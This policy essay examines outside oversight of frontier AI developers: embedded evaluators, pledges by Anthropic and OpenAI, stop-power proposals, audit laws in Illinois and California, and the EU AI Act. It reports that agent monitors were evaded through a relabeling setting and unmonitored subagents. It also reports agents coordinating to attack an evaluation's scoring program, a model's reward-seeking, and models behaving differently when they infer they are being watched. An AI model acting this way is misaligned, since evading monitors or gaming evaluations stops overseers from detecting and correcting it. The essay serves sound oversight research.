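METR tested this in March 2026, in what Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the software that monitors the company's own agents. The monitors covered only activity labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and changing a single setting made an agent's activity appear to come from somewhere else. The evaluator also found that nobody was monitoring subagents, which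 an agent starts to do part of a job, and that simple tricks reliably fooled the monitors. Anthropic fixed the subagent problem within 24 hours. METR described the labeling flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

One person's three weeks at one company is a small sample. But no amount of questioning the model would have revealed these flaws, and Anthropic's staff had missed them despite having good reason to look.

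Developers have reasons to hesitate to host evaluators, who may overhear plans for the next model or find something embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues propose protecting trade secrets through vetting, company-owned laptops, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. They note that an evaluator under these restrictions might pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be able to move straight to a rival. Working on site can also be safer than working remotely, because a remote evaluator needs login credentials that someone could steal. They argue that developers will largely have to accept embarrassing findings, since the evaluation is meant to uncover them.

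### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident was the first emergency in which a developer tried this approach. OpenAI let in two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site and that OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. They used the later visits to clear up questions and address limitations in earlier versions of their report. They also asked how OpenAI had constructed the datasets it gave them and requested a more complete set of transcripts.

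METR published the findings on August 26. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

That conclusion matters beyond this incident. During training, OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had already become more inclined to seek reward, and Charnock and colleagues infer that OpenAI has not fully removed the tendency from later models. If they are right, tighter network restrictions would make another break-in harder but leave the cause in place. OpenAI might have reached the same conclusion alone, but readers would then have had to rely on the company's account of why its agents attacked someone.

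The investigation had serious limits. The three investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. To read everything on the agents' board while on site, each would have had to get through almost 3,900 messages and files a day, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterward that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Until there are many more investigators of AI incidents, they may therefore have to rely on tools with some of the faults they are investigating.

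OpenAI also kept considerable control over what the report disclosed. The agreement let it redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms, although the report explained the significance of the redactions. Mother Jones dismisses the report as "not exactly a complete study". The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral reader, but the investigators had acknowledged the main weaknesses themselves.

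### The pledges of September 2026

Amodei made the first promise on September 12, in the essay that called on the industry to pace its work. He wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who would verify that it follows the safety practices it announces. The evaluators would have desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops, ongoing access, and permissions comparable to those of its own risk assessors. Anthropic could remove sensitive material from their reports, such as trade secrets and legally privileged documents, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable.

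Altman responded the same day by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Musk and Nadella supported the approach in general terms, which committed xAI and Microsoft to little.

Anthropic had a head start because it had hosted one METR visitor for three weeks in March, though a permanent team is a much larger undertaking. Google and Meta had accepted a weaker form of scrutiny. Along with Anthropic and OpenAI, they answered a detailed METR questionnaire about what their models could do, how they used them internally and how they monitored them. All four shared nonpublic information for the resulting *Frontier Risk Report*, which METR could publish without their approval. METR had more editorial freedom than it did a month later with GPT-5.6 Sol, but it relied on the companies to answer the questionnaire fully.

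Six days after the pledges, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the evaluation lab Transluce. The letter's conditions for access resemble Amodei's: evaluators should have the same access to systems, data and offices as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and should be able to speak with staff candidly and one on one.

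The letter sets stricter conditions for protecting evaluators after an unfavorable report. A developer should not own or govern the evaluating organization or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. The signatories also want protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding secure enough that evaluators are confident they can continue after an unfavorable conclusion. Companies should host several organizations with different expertise and let them disagree publicly. Evaluators should have direct contact with the company's board, and the company should have only a limited time to request redactions. Without these protections, a company could keep every promise about access and still make it very difficult for an evaluator to report what it found.

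*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) offers a scale for comparing such arrangements, with four "assurance levels" that run from audits of limited duration to continuous verification meant to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. The six days at OpenAI would presumably rank near the bottom. Amodei promised an arrangement closer to the top, at least in duration.

### GovAI's resident team and Apollo's tested claims

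Charnock and colleagues, whose paper sets out GovAI's design, break the idea into seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle beforehand:

1. What do the evaluators examine?
2. How do they gather information?
3. How long do they stay?
4. When do they come?
5. What terms govern access, security, independence and legal protection?
6. What do they publish?
7. Who hears about a serious problem?

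Their own answers amount to a team of evaluators that stays in the company continuously, because models, permissions and monitoring tools change so often that findings soon go out of date. The team would examine, at a minimum, how the company monitors its internal agents, how it restricts them, and whether its models are aligned, meaning that they pursue what their developers intend. It could interview staff, attend relevant meetings and read internal messages. If it asked for more, the company would have to agree or give a specific reason for refusing.

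Regulators in other industries already place inspectors inside companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and a federal regulator keeps examiners inside banks with assets above $500 billion. These inspectors have a legal right to be there, while an evaluator embedded in an AI company so far needs the company's permission.

Apollo's approach starts from specific safety claims and asks whether the evidence supports them. It proposes "training-run assessments", in which an outsider studies how a model developed: the intermediate versions, the training tasks, the rewards, and what the developer did when warning signs appeared. In its project at OpenAI, Apollo will test four claims:

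- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' control.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behavior.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did reason about subversion, someone could detect the reasoning.

A small team can finish this work, and readers will know exactly what it examined. A claim such as the third could also turn out to be plainly false. But the team may miss a problem that nobody thought to make a claim about. GovAI's resident team has more freedom to follow an unexpected lead, as METR's visitor did at Anthropic, but people who share an office for years may become reluctant to criticize each other. Charnock et al. suggest that off-site colleagues periodically review the team's findings. The two approaches could fairly easily be combined by having a resident team also test published claims.

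In both designs, the company has a say in which questions evaluators investigate. GovAI's evaluators would choose what to pursue within an agreed scope, while Apollo and OpenAI agree in advance on claims, models and periods. Neither design lets an outside group add a question.

The evaluators write the public reports in both cases. GovAI wants detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would respond publicly to each, explaining which recommendations it will adopt, by when, and why it rejects any others. Evaluators would also state whether redactions had affected their conclusions. Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and one on evaluations, internal use and detectability.

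Payment is less clear. Charnock and colleagues and the Evaluator Forum both rule out payments that depend on the result, but an evaluator on a fixed fee may still want another contract. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, which addresses personal conflicts but not the organization's need for work. Stan Ventures, a marketing company, mentions the funding of external groups in its summary of OpenAI's 2025 testing program. ITPro and public radio covered the November 2026 program without reporting who pays for it.

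Under GovAI's design, evaluators who find something alarming must tell a senior employee responsible for safety, who must oversee the response. Serious or unresolved problems would then go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Charnock and colleagues think the worst cases should eventually reach a government agency, but they leave this out of their starting package. While participation is voluntary, a company that fears being reported to the authorities can decline to host evaluators. METR's public report on its March visit describes no formal procedure for a flaw that Anthropic refused to fix. Anthropic did fix the most urgent flaw, but another repair might be expensive or delay a release. GovAI's evaluators could then escalate and publish, but they could not halt anything, so other reformers want a compulsory reviewer that can.

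### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for the first phase of its own program. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Depending on the task, these include source code, training data, monitoring systems, models saved at different stages of training, and discussions with researchers and engineers. OpenAI said the program supported its commitments under the White House accord.

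Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They can examine selected released and unreleased models, training data, records of rewards and reasoning, and cases that the company's monitors have flagged. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavorable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo may suggest names. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

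Apollo may publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can publish an employee's statement, for example that a monitor was switched off for a week, only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule may keep a mistaken remark from being published as fact. It may also make the most informative conversations the hardest to use, because careful employees will know that anything they say may go back to management for confirmation.

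METR is to study misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample the saved models, training records and monitoring records. The two organizations have also preliminarily agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope. METR had asked for more in October, when it proposed a broad survey of misalignment and wrote that independent researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive".

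Transluce will check whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and cover what they should. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes a six-week engagement in which Transluce cannot publicly share results about internal-only models. Outsiders have the least chance of learning about those models any other way. According to Mother Jones, Transluce can speak only with researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the six-week engagement with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would have broader access and would learn how test results affect decisions to release a model.

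Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will use their own software to watch training runs, find faults and improve alignment. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the "primary audience" for the results, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. The work sounds useful, but Goodfire will be helping to improve the systems it studies, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in favor of its independence. Even so, an evaluator that does this kind of work for a developer would have trouble meeting the Evaluator Forum's condition about other significant business.

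### The November program against the September promise

Critics mostly compare these terms with Altman's phrase "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She asked people to imagine being an employee who could discuss the company only with approved coworkers. She said conversations with staff matter because evaluators learn from them what they are missing. Tomek Korbak, a dismissed OpenAI safety researcher who had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to quietly abandon.

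OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak with other employees and have a process for getting a company statement about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

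The critics' reading of Altman's promise is more convincing, because an employee doesn't usually need permission to talk to a colleague. OpenAI is right that the industry lacks standards, but Charnock and colleagues and the Evaluator Forum had both published detailed proposals in September, and OpenAI could have adopted them or explained why not. Some restrictions would be reasonable even under GovAI's design, which limits evaluators to what comparable staff can see and allows the company to supervise them. A list of approved employees is harder to reconcile with that design, because it would give evaluators access to relevant people by default and require the company to justify each refusal.

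The program is still an advance on earlier practice. In June METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its findings about GPT-5.6 Sol, but in November Apollo could publish a conclusion that OpenAI disliked. Assessors will also see how models behave during training, which the old tests could not show. Thezvi credits the company for this and for voluntarily choosing good evaluators. But he points out that none of the four tasks covers what he considers the main job, checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That was also the purpose Amodei gave for embedding evaluators.

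The assessors also had some bargaining power, and it isn't clear that they used it well. Steinhardt signed the Evaluator Forum's letter in September, but his organization accepted narrower terms in November. The signatories were acting in a personal capacity, and an evaluator may reasonably prefer six weeks of limited access to none. A company can also choose among evaluators and offer each different terms, so one that holds out for the full conditions may lose the work to another.

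### A safe system and an unwise goal

Suppose Apollo finishes its four months and finds all four claims true. The models have not tried to subvert anyone, and OpenAI would probably notice if they did. But the team now thinks OpenAI should not be trying to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, because no company should come to depend on research that few people understand. Can Apollo say so?

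Apollo could probably publish the opinion, because the redaction terms concern confidential information and an opinion about a publicly announced goal contains none. But the opinion would not be a finding on any of the four claims, so OpenAI could thank Apollo for its assessment and ignore the opinion. If Apollo had based its opinion partly on doubts it heard from OpenAI's researchers, it would also need the company's attestation or independent proof before publishing those doubts.

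GovAI's design would let evaluators ask technical staff whether current alignment methods will still work in three, six and twelve months. Evaluators could also compare how quickly models are improving at alignment research and at research that makes AI more capable. If alignment were falling behind, that would be a strong argument against the 2028 target, and Charnock and colleagues say that such evidence could inform decisions about the pace of development. They also want embedded evaluators to check compliance with any future agreement to slow down, though someone else would already have decided what pace is acceptable.

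So under either design, an evaluator can object to a goal by showing that it is unsafe, but not on the grounds that it would concentrate power or that people don't want it. Those objections also wouldn't qualify for GovAI's emergency route to a government body, which would cover cases such as possible violations of the law and imminent threats to safety.

There are good reasons to keep evaluators out of disputes over a company's strategy. OpenAI picked Apollo and METR for their technical skill, and nobody elected them to decide what kind of AI the world should have. Similarly, a government inspector who certifies a bridge doesn't normally judge whether the town needed it. An evaluator that campaigned against its host's strategy would also find it harder to persuade skeptics that its safety findings were impartial, and other companies might refuse to let it in.

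The comparison works only if the town had some other way to decide about the bridge. With such a process in place, evaluators could supply the facts and leave the judgment to others. They could, for instance, verify how much of its research OpenAI has handed over to agents, which outsiders currently know only from the company's own measurements. None of the four assessors has been given that task. Apollo's researchers can still publish an essay against the 2028 goal, but they would have to leave out the confidential information they learned at OpenAI.

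## The view that outside review must be compulsory and able to stop a decision

Even if Apollo found that one of OpenAI's four safety claims was false and published the finding, OpenAI could continue the same training run. Some reformers therefore want a reviewer that a company can't turn away and that can halt a decision before the company carries it out. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue for such a reviewer in *Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they might gain if companies adopted their plan.

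### The argument for a stop

Supporters of compulsory review point out that a company can ignore advice. Anthropic quickly fixed the gap in subagent monitoring that METR's visitor found, but that repair presumably took little effort. A company would find it much harder to follow advice to postpone a release for three months while a competitor prepares its own. If the company rejects the advice, the evaluator can publish it and hope that customers, investors or politicians react in time.

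The second premise is that being paid by a company can influence a reviewer even if nobody is corrupt. The company can end the contract or decline to renew it, and the reviewer knows this while writing the report. Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask of any reviewer "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". They take their standard of independence from NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks any software whose failure could kill astronauts.

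Finally, a stop is useful only if it comes before the decision takes effect. Nobody can recall a model's weights once the developer has published them, and a model may have been writing a company's code for weeks before anyone considers releasing it. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as requiring that identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while this can still change the outcome, and that they answer for failing to do so.

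These premises are hard to dispute, but they show only that a reviewer who can't stop a decision can fail. They don't show that an outsider would use the power to stop one well. Companies can also stop themselves, as OpenAI did in the summer. A supporter of this view would reply that OpenAI paused only after the Hugging Face break-in, and that no outsider could have made it pause in May.

### A supervisor with pooled funding

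Rosenbacke and colleagues want to introduce their plan in stages. A company would first publish who can stop which actions, which it could do alone and without slowing down. A contract would then give an outsider the power to stop certain actions, and eventually a law would bind companies that refuse to sign. They ask only for the first stage now, so the paper is less radical than its title suggests.

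In the first stage, each consequential decision would have a named owner, who must be a person rather than a committee. Before acting, the company would record the evidence, the objections, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. Releasing a model is the last of many decisions, so the record would also have to cover earlier ones, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to treat as minor. The public would see a summary that named the owner and noted whether anyone had objected, but the objectors' names would stay confidential.

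Holding people personally responsible for a decision can make the decision worse. A surgeon can keep his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients, and an executive who fears blame can choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want any later review to ask whether the decision's owner dealt properly with the evidence and warnings, even if the decision turned out badly.

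The stop arrives with the contract. An independent team would work inside each company, much like the embedded evaluators, but all participating companies would pay into a common fund that an independent body administers. No company could then punish an unfavorable report by cutting off its reviewers' pay. The team would take a concern first to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. At the top of this path, one person who doesn't report to the chief executive could halt any action on a short published list:

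- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox, a closed environment for running them safely

The contract would also have to specify how much evidence a stop requires and how long it lasts. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend, a fast appeal, and a published reason for every override. The supervisor would also have to record its decisions not to act, because the power to stop a decision offers no protection if it is never used.

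Under the plan, an independent body would hear the most serious disputes and decide whether to extend a stop. But the body described in the paper's appendix has five to seven members and judges only whether companies have properly answered questions about who holds control. It doesn't inspect models and can't stop anything. Deciding whether a training run is too dangerous to resume would take a technical staff, so the plan needs either a second body or a very different one.

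Pooled funding still leaves the companies some influence, because the largest contributors could threaten to leave together. The appendix caps each contributor at 20% of the independent body's own budget and requires two years of committed funding before the body publishes its first judgment. The cap means the body needs at least five contributors, and there are only a handful of frontier developers, so the appendix also calls for large investors to pay.

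The contract is weakest when a company would lose the most by stopping. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a company could withdraw, restructure, or move the work to another country. They want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to make supervision a condition of doing business. The stops would take effect only after a set number of companies had signed, so that no early signer would have to stop alone. They still think binding unwilling companies will require a law with licenses and sanctions. Open-weight models are even harder to supervise, because anyone can run them where no supervisor is present.

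### The time to build and the time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose publishing two durations for every new generation of model: how long it took to build, from the start of training until it was ready for release, and how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review with a scope fixed in advance. They call the second the time to check rather than the time to understand, because understanding may never be complete.

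Neither number measures safety, since a review's length doesn't determine its quality. A growing gap between them is a warning that unresolved questions are piling up, which the paper calls "review debt". The part that could delay a company is a rule, published in advance, about what it must finish before its next major step. The rule might require certain evaluations and a review of every serious incident. At first a company that broke its own rule would only have to explain itself in public, but under the contract the supervisor could enforce the rule.

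OpenAI engineers first noticed unauthorized traffic in May 2026, but its significance became clear only in a July audit, about two months later. Work on new models continued in between, and METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. A rule requiring OpenAI to explain any unauthorized traffic before its next round of evaluations might have led it to investigate earlier. The rule might also have failed, because someone would first have had to decide that the traffic was serious enough to count. Rosenbacke and colleagues say companies should record such intervals, but don't claim that two months is typical.

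Stopping work is also of little use if it resumes before anyone understands what caused the problem. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI erased the agents' message board while rebuilding the service they relied on, but a few days after evaluations resumed, the agents had set up another.

### Assurance levels and regulatory markets

*Frontier AI Auditing* is mainly about how good the evidence is. The paper comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which former OpenAI policy chief Miles Brundage launched in January 2026. He wrote the paper with more than 30 researchers and governance experts. Its four assurance levels indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit. Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute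 for independent AI safety audits*. Level 4 would be "treaty-grade", presumably meaning that rival governments could rely on it.

The paper recommends Level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Besides released products, auditors would examine a company's internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes safety decisions.

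A Level 4 auditor could be almost certain that a company was about to do something reckless and still have no power to prevent it, because an assurance level doesn't determine what happens after the audit. A supervisor that could stop a decision but had only Level 1 evidence would be halting work it barely understood. A contract could combine assurance levels with the power to stop, for example by allowing an emergency stop on limited evidence and requiring a higher level of assurance to extend it.

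In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose another way to make review compulsory. A government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private overseers that can achieve them. Every company in the field must buy oversight from a licensed overseer of its choice. The overseers write the detailed rules and compete with each other, while the government checks their results and can withdraw a license. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel on AI lists regulatory markets among its options.

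Under this system, the government doesn't need to know how to test a frontier model, and private overseers can pay salaries that a ministry can't. But a company will be tempted to choose a lenient overseer, and the government can prevent this only if it can tell which overseers are failing. That is feasible when the harm is car accidents, which happen often enough to count. An overseer of frontier models might have a perfect record for years only because the rare disaster it was supposed to prevent hadn't happened yet. Pooled funding avoids the temptation because the company doesn't choose its reviewer.

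### What Illinois and California have enacted

American states have started to require outside review by law, but without giving reviewers the power to stop a decision. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large developers, and the first to require annual independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies these duties to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

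From 2028 such a company must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A third party must audit the company's compliance each year. The company chooses and pays this auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but the audit provisions don't stop the company from hiring someone else the following year.

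The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, although the company may require the auditor to read documents on site or without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, with a justification for the redactions. The company decides what to redact, on limited grounds such as trade secrets and security. An opinion article in the Financial Express suggests that an independent security expert could decide instead.

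The larger weakness is that the auditor mostly checks whether a company follows its own plan. The act lists ten topics the plan must address, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the risks of internal use, but the company sets the thresholds, so a developer with lax thresholds could pass. The auditor may recommend improvements but can't delay a training run or a release, and a yearly audit will often come after both.

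According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for a company that barely meets the act's revenue threshold, $3 million is only 0.6% of annual revenue. The act gives outsiders a small role by letting anyone report a critical safety incident to the state, which may review the report but doesn't have to.

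California enacted two related laws on September 9, 2026, and neither requires a company to undergo an audit. Under the first, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 2028 to decide what an auditor must show to become an "independent verification organization". A company may then hire one at market rates, and the fee can't depend on the result. These organizations must report to the agency and the legislature on their methods and changes in their funding, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish findings about a particular company. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

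The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, they must register before selling audits of the internal AI controls that companies need to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not audit work they helped design, which deals with the example Desai raised about the White House accord. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who had a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. The final law bars auditors from taking a job with the company only while the audit is under way, whereas an earlier version would have barred this for a year after the audit. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules from the register, but this doesn't directly affect the audited company.

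| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may review? | A third party with expertise in frontier AI safety and no financial tie to the company | An auditor that the state has designated | A registered auditor without a conflict of interest |
| Who chooses and pays the reviewer? | The company | The company, if it wants a review | The company |
| What does the public see? | A summary and a redacted report | The state's criteria for auditors | The auditor's registration details |
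| Can the reviewer stop anything? | No, though the attorney general can seek penalties | No | No |

### Too few reviewers and no agreed standard

Compulsory review would need many more reviewers than now exist. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes an interview with Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. At its launch AVERI was raising money for a staff of 14, and only three people investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that many supervisors will have worked for a developer or will do so later. They propose a waiting period between the two jobs, which is sensible but would make recruitment harder.

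The shortage is a good reason to require approval for only a few kinds of action. A small team at each of a few companies could probably monitor large training runs, major releases and agents running outside a sandbox. If companies needed approval for every update, they would spend their time waiting, and the supervisor would soon be under pressure to approve updates without reading the submissions.

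The lack of an agreed standard is a more serious problem. An accountant can check a company's books against published rules, but Krywko reports that there is no comparable standard for a rigorous audit of frontier AI. Illinois tells its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which doesn't provide such a standard. According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature for this reason and warned that a register without clear standards would encourage audits of questionable quality.

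Methods for testing models are unsettled too. In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models behave somewhat differently depending on who they infer is asking, and tend to answer more cautiously when they infer that the user is from an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but newer models' visible reasoning no longer shows that they have recognized the user, so a reviewer may not notice the difference.

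A supervisor that can stop a company's decision needs a standard more than an adviser does, because the company can reasonably ask what rule it broke. It may be best to start with facts that people can check without agreeing on what makes AI safe, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised and explained its last incident. Similarly, a rule against releasing a model before its reviews are finished would let a supervisor delay a release without proving that the model was dangerous, although a company could finish every review and still release a dangerous model.

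### Mistaken stops and misleading approvals

If a supervisor halts a training run for six weeks and then finds nothing wrong, the company has lost time to its rivals, may have left expensive computers idle, and may want compensation. US federal law largely protects the government from claims over its officials' discretionary decisions, but a private supervisor working under contract might have little protection beyond what the contract provides.

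A supervisor that could owe damages on this scale would hardly ever stop anything, but full immunity might make it careless with other people's money. A reasonable contract would protect the supervisor from liability for stops made in good faith on the required evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose limiting the damage with short emergency stops and fast appeals, but they don't discuss compensation.

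Even a well-protected supervisor would probably lean toward approval, because a company that is wrongly stopped knows it and has good lawyers, while the people harmed by a mistaken approval may not learn of it for years. Recording every decision not to act would correct this a little, since someone could later ask why the supervisor had let a risky release go ahead.

An approval can also protect a company from lawsuits by the people it harms. The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have given civil immunity for harms caused by AI that a state-designated private organization had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May the bill offered only a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut in court, as the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains.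 The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a later draft that would have created a state commission to write audit standards. The final law has no such commission, and under it an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

The original bargain resembled a regulatory market in which companies volunteered for oversight in return for legal protection. Its flaw was that a company might want the certificate much more than the scrutiny. Legislators were right to remove the immunity, but doing so also removed the main reason to volunteer. Compulsory review needs no such reward, so it can preserve victims' right to sue.

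Desai warns that customers may take a favorable report on a narrow question for a general endorsement. Giving a supervisor the power to stop a release could make this worse. If the supervisor could have blocked a release and didn't, the company will present that as approval, even if the supervisor only checked that the required reviews were complete.

### Whether a stop reaches a company's priorities

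The supervisor in *Who Can Say No?* could not veto OpenAI's aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It could stop a training run that served this aim if the run was large enough and there were grounds for a stop, such as unfinished reviews. The run could go ahead once OpenAI had dealt with those grounds.

A strict rule that reviews must be finished before work continues comes closest to controlling the pace of development. If a company couldn't start training its next model until an independent team had checked the current one, it could develop models only as fast as reviewers could check them. Rosenbacke and colleagues say they aren't asking how fast is too fast, but such a rule would in effect limit how fast companies could go.

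Compulsory review would leave gaps if it covered only the largest training runs. When OpenAI restricted its work on Astra in August, it shifted most of the freed computing power to other models. Stopping work on one model may therefore harm a company less than it claims and slow its overall work less than critics hope.

A developer with no review debt could also devote all its computing power to automating its own research and none to medicine, and the supervisor would have no grounds to object.

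The record of decisions could cover more decisions than the power to stop them does. A company could record its choice of goals as it would a model release, with a named owner and written answers to objections. Critics of the 2028 target would then at least know who had chosen it and whether anyone inside the company had objected. But Rosenbacke and colleagues don't give the public a formal way to add an objection to the record.

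Reformers could also let a supervisor block a company's goals, but technical expertise wouldn't give the supervisor grounds for refusing one. A single unelected official with a veto over research agendas would be making industrial policy, which is close to the concentration of power that Zuckerberg fears. People who support such a veto usually want a legislature to hold it.

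## The view that legislatures, regulators and courts should decide

Anyone who wants a supervisor with a veto over a company's plans has to explain who appoints that supervisor and who can remove them. Supporters of public authority would have elected legislatures set limits on AI development, regulators apply them, and courts settle disputes. Outside experts could still advise, but they would get their powers from the law rather than from a company's invitation.

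### What only a public body can do

A legislature can bind a developer without its consent. A company can decline to sign the White House accord or withdraw from the supervision contract that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, but it can't opt out of a statute while doing business where the statute applies. A law also eases the fear that a careful company will lose to a careless one, because it slows both. OpenAI makes a similar argument when it is the target. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri wants rules for "the entire AI industry – not just one company", according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

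Public bodies can also compel evidence. Apollo's assessors at OpenAI see what the company has agreed to show them, and they can report a refusal but can't force the company to comply. A state attorney general can issue a subpoena, ask a judge to enforce it, and have the company punished if it still refuses.

Finally, voters can replace the people in charge. An election doesn't settle what the public interest is, but it gives the losing side another chance in a few years. This accountability to voters matters most for decisions about the technology's direction. A legislature, unlike an evaluator, has a mandate to decide that nobody should build a system, even a safe one. It doesn't need to know more about machine learning than OpenAI does, because the people who will live with a technology have a claim to decide whether they want it.

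How much this argument is worth in practice depends on what public bodies have done with their authority.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Developers of the most powerful ones (presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold) must evaluate their models, reduce large-scale risks to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, through steps of increasing severity:

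1. It can request documents and information from the developer.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code.
3. It can tell the developer to comply with the act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

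The act calls the first and third steps "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that ignores them or refuses access for an evaluation. The fine can reach 3% of turnover, so a company with a turnover of $50 billion would risk a fine of $1.5 billion, compared with at most $3 million under the Illinois law.

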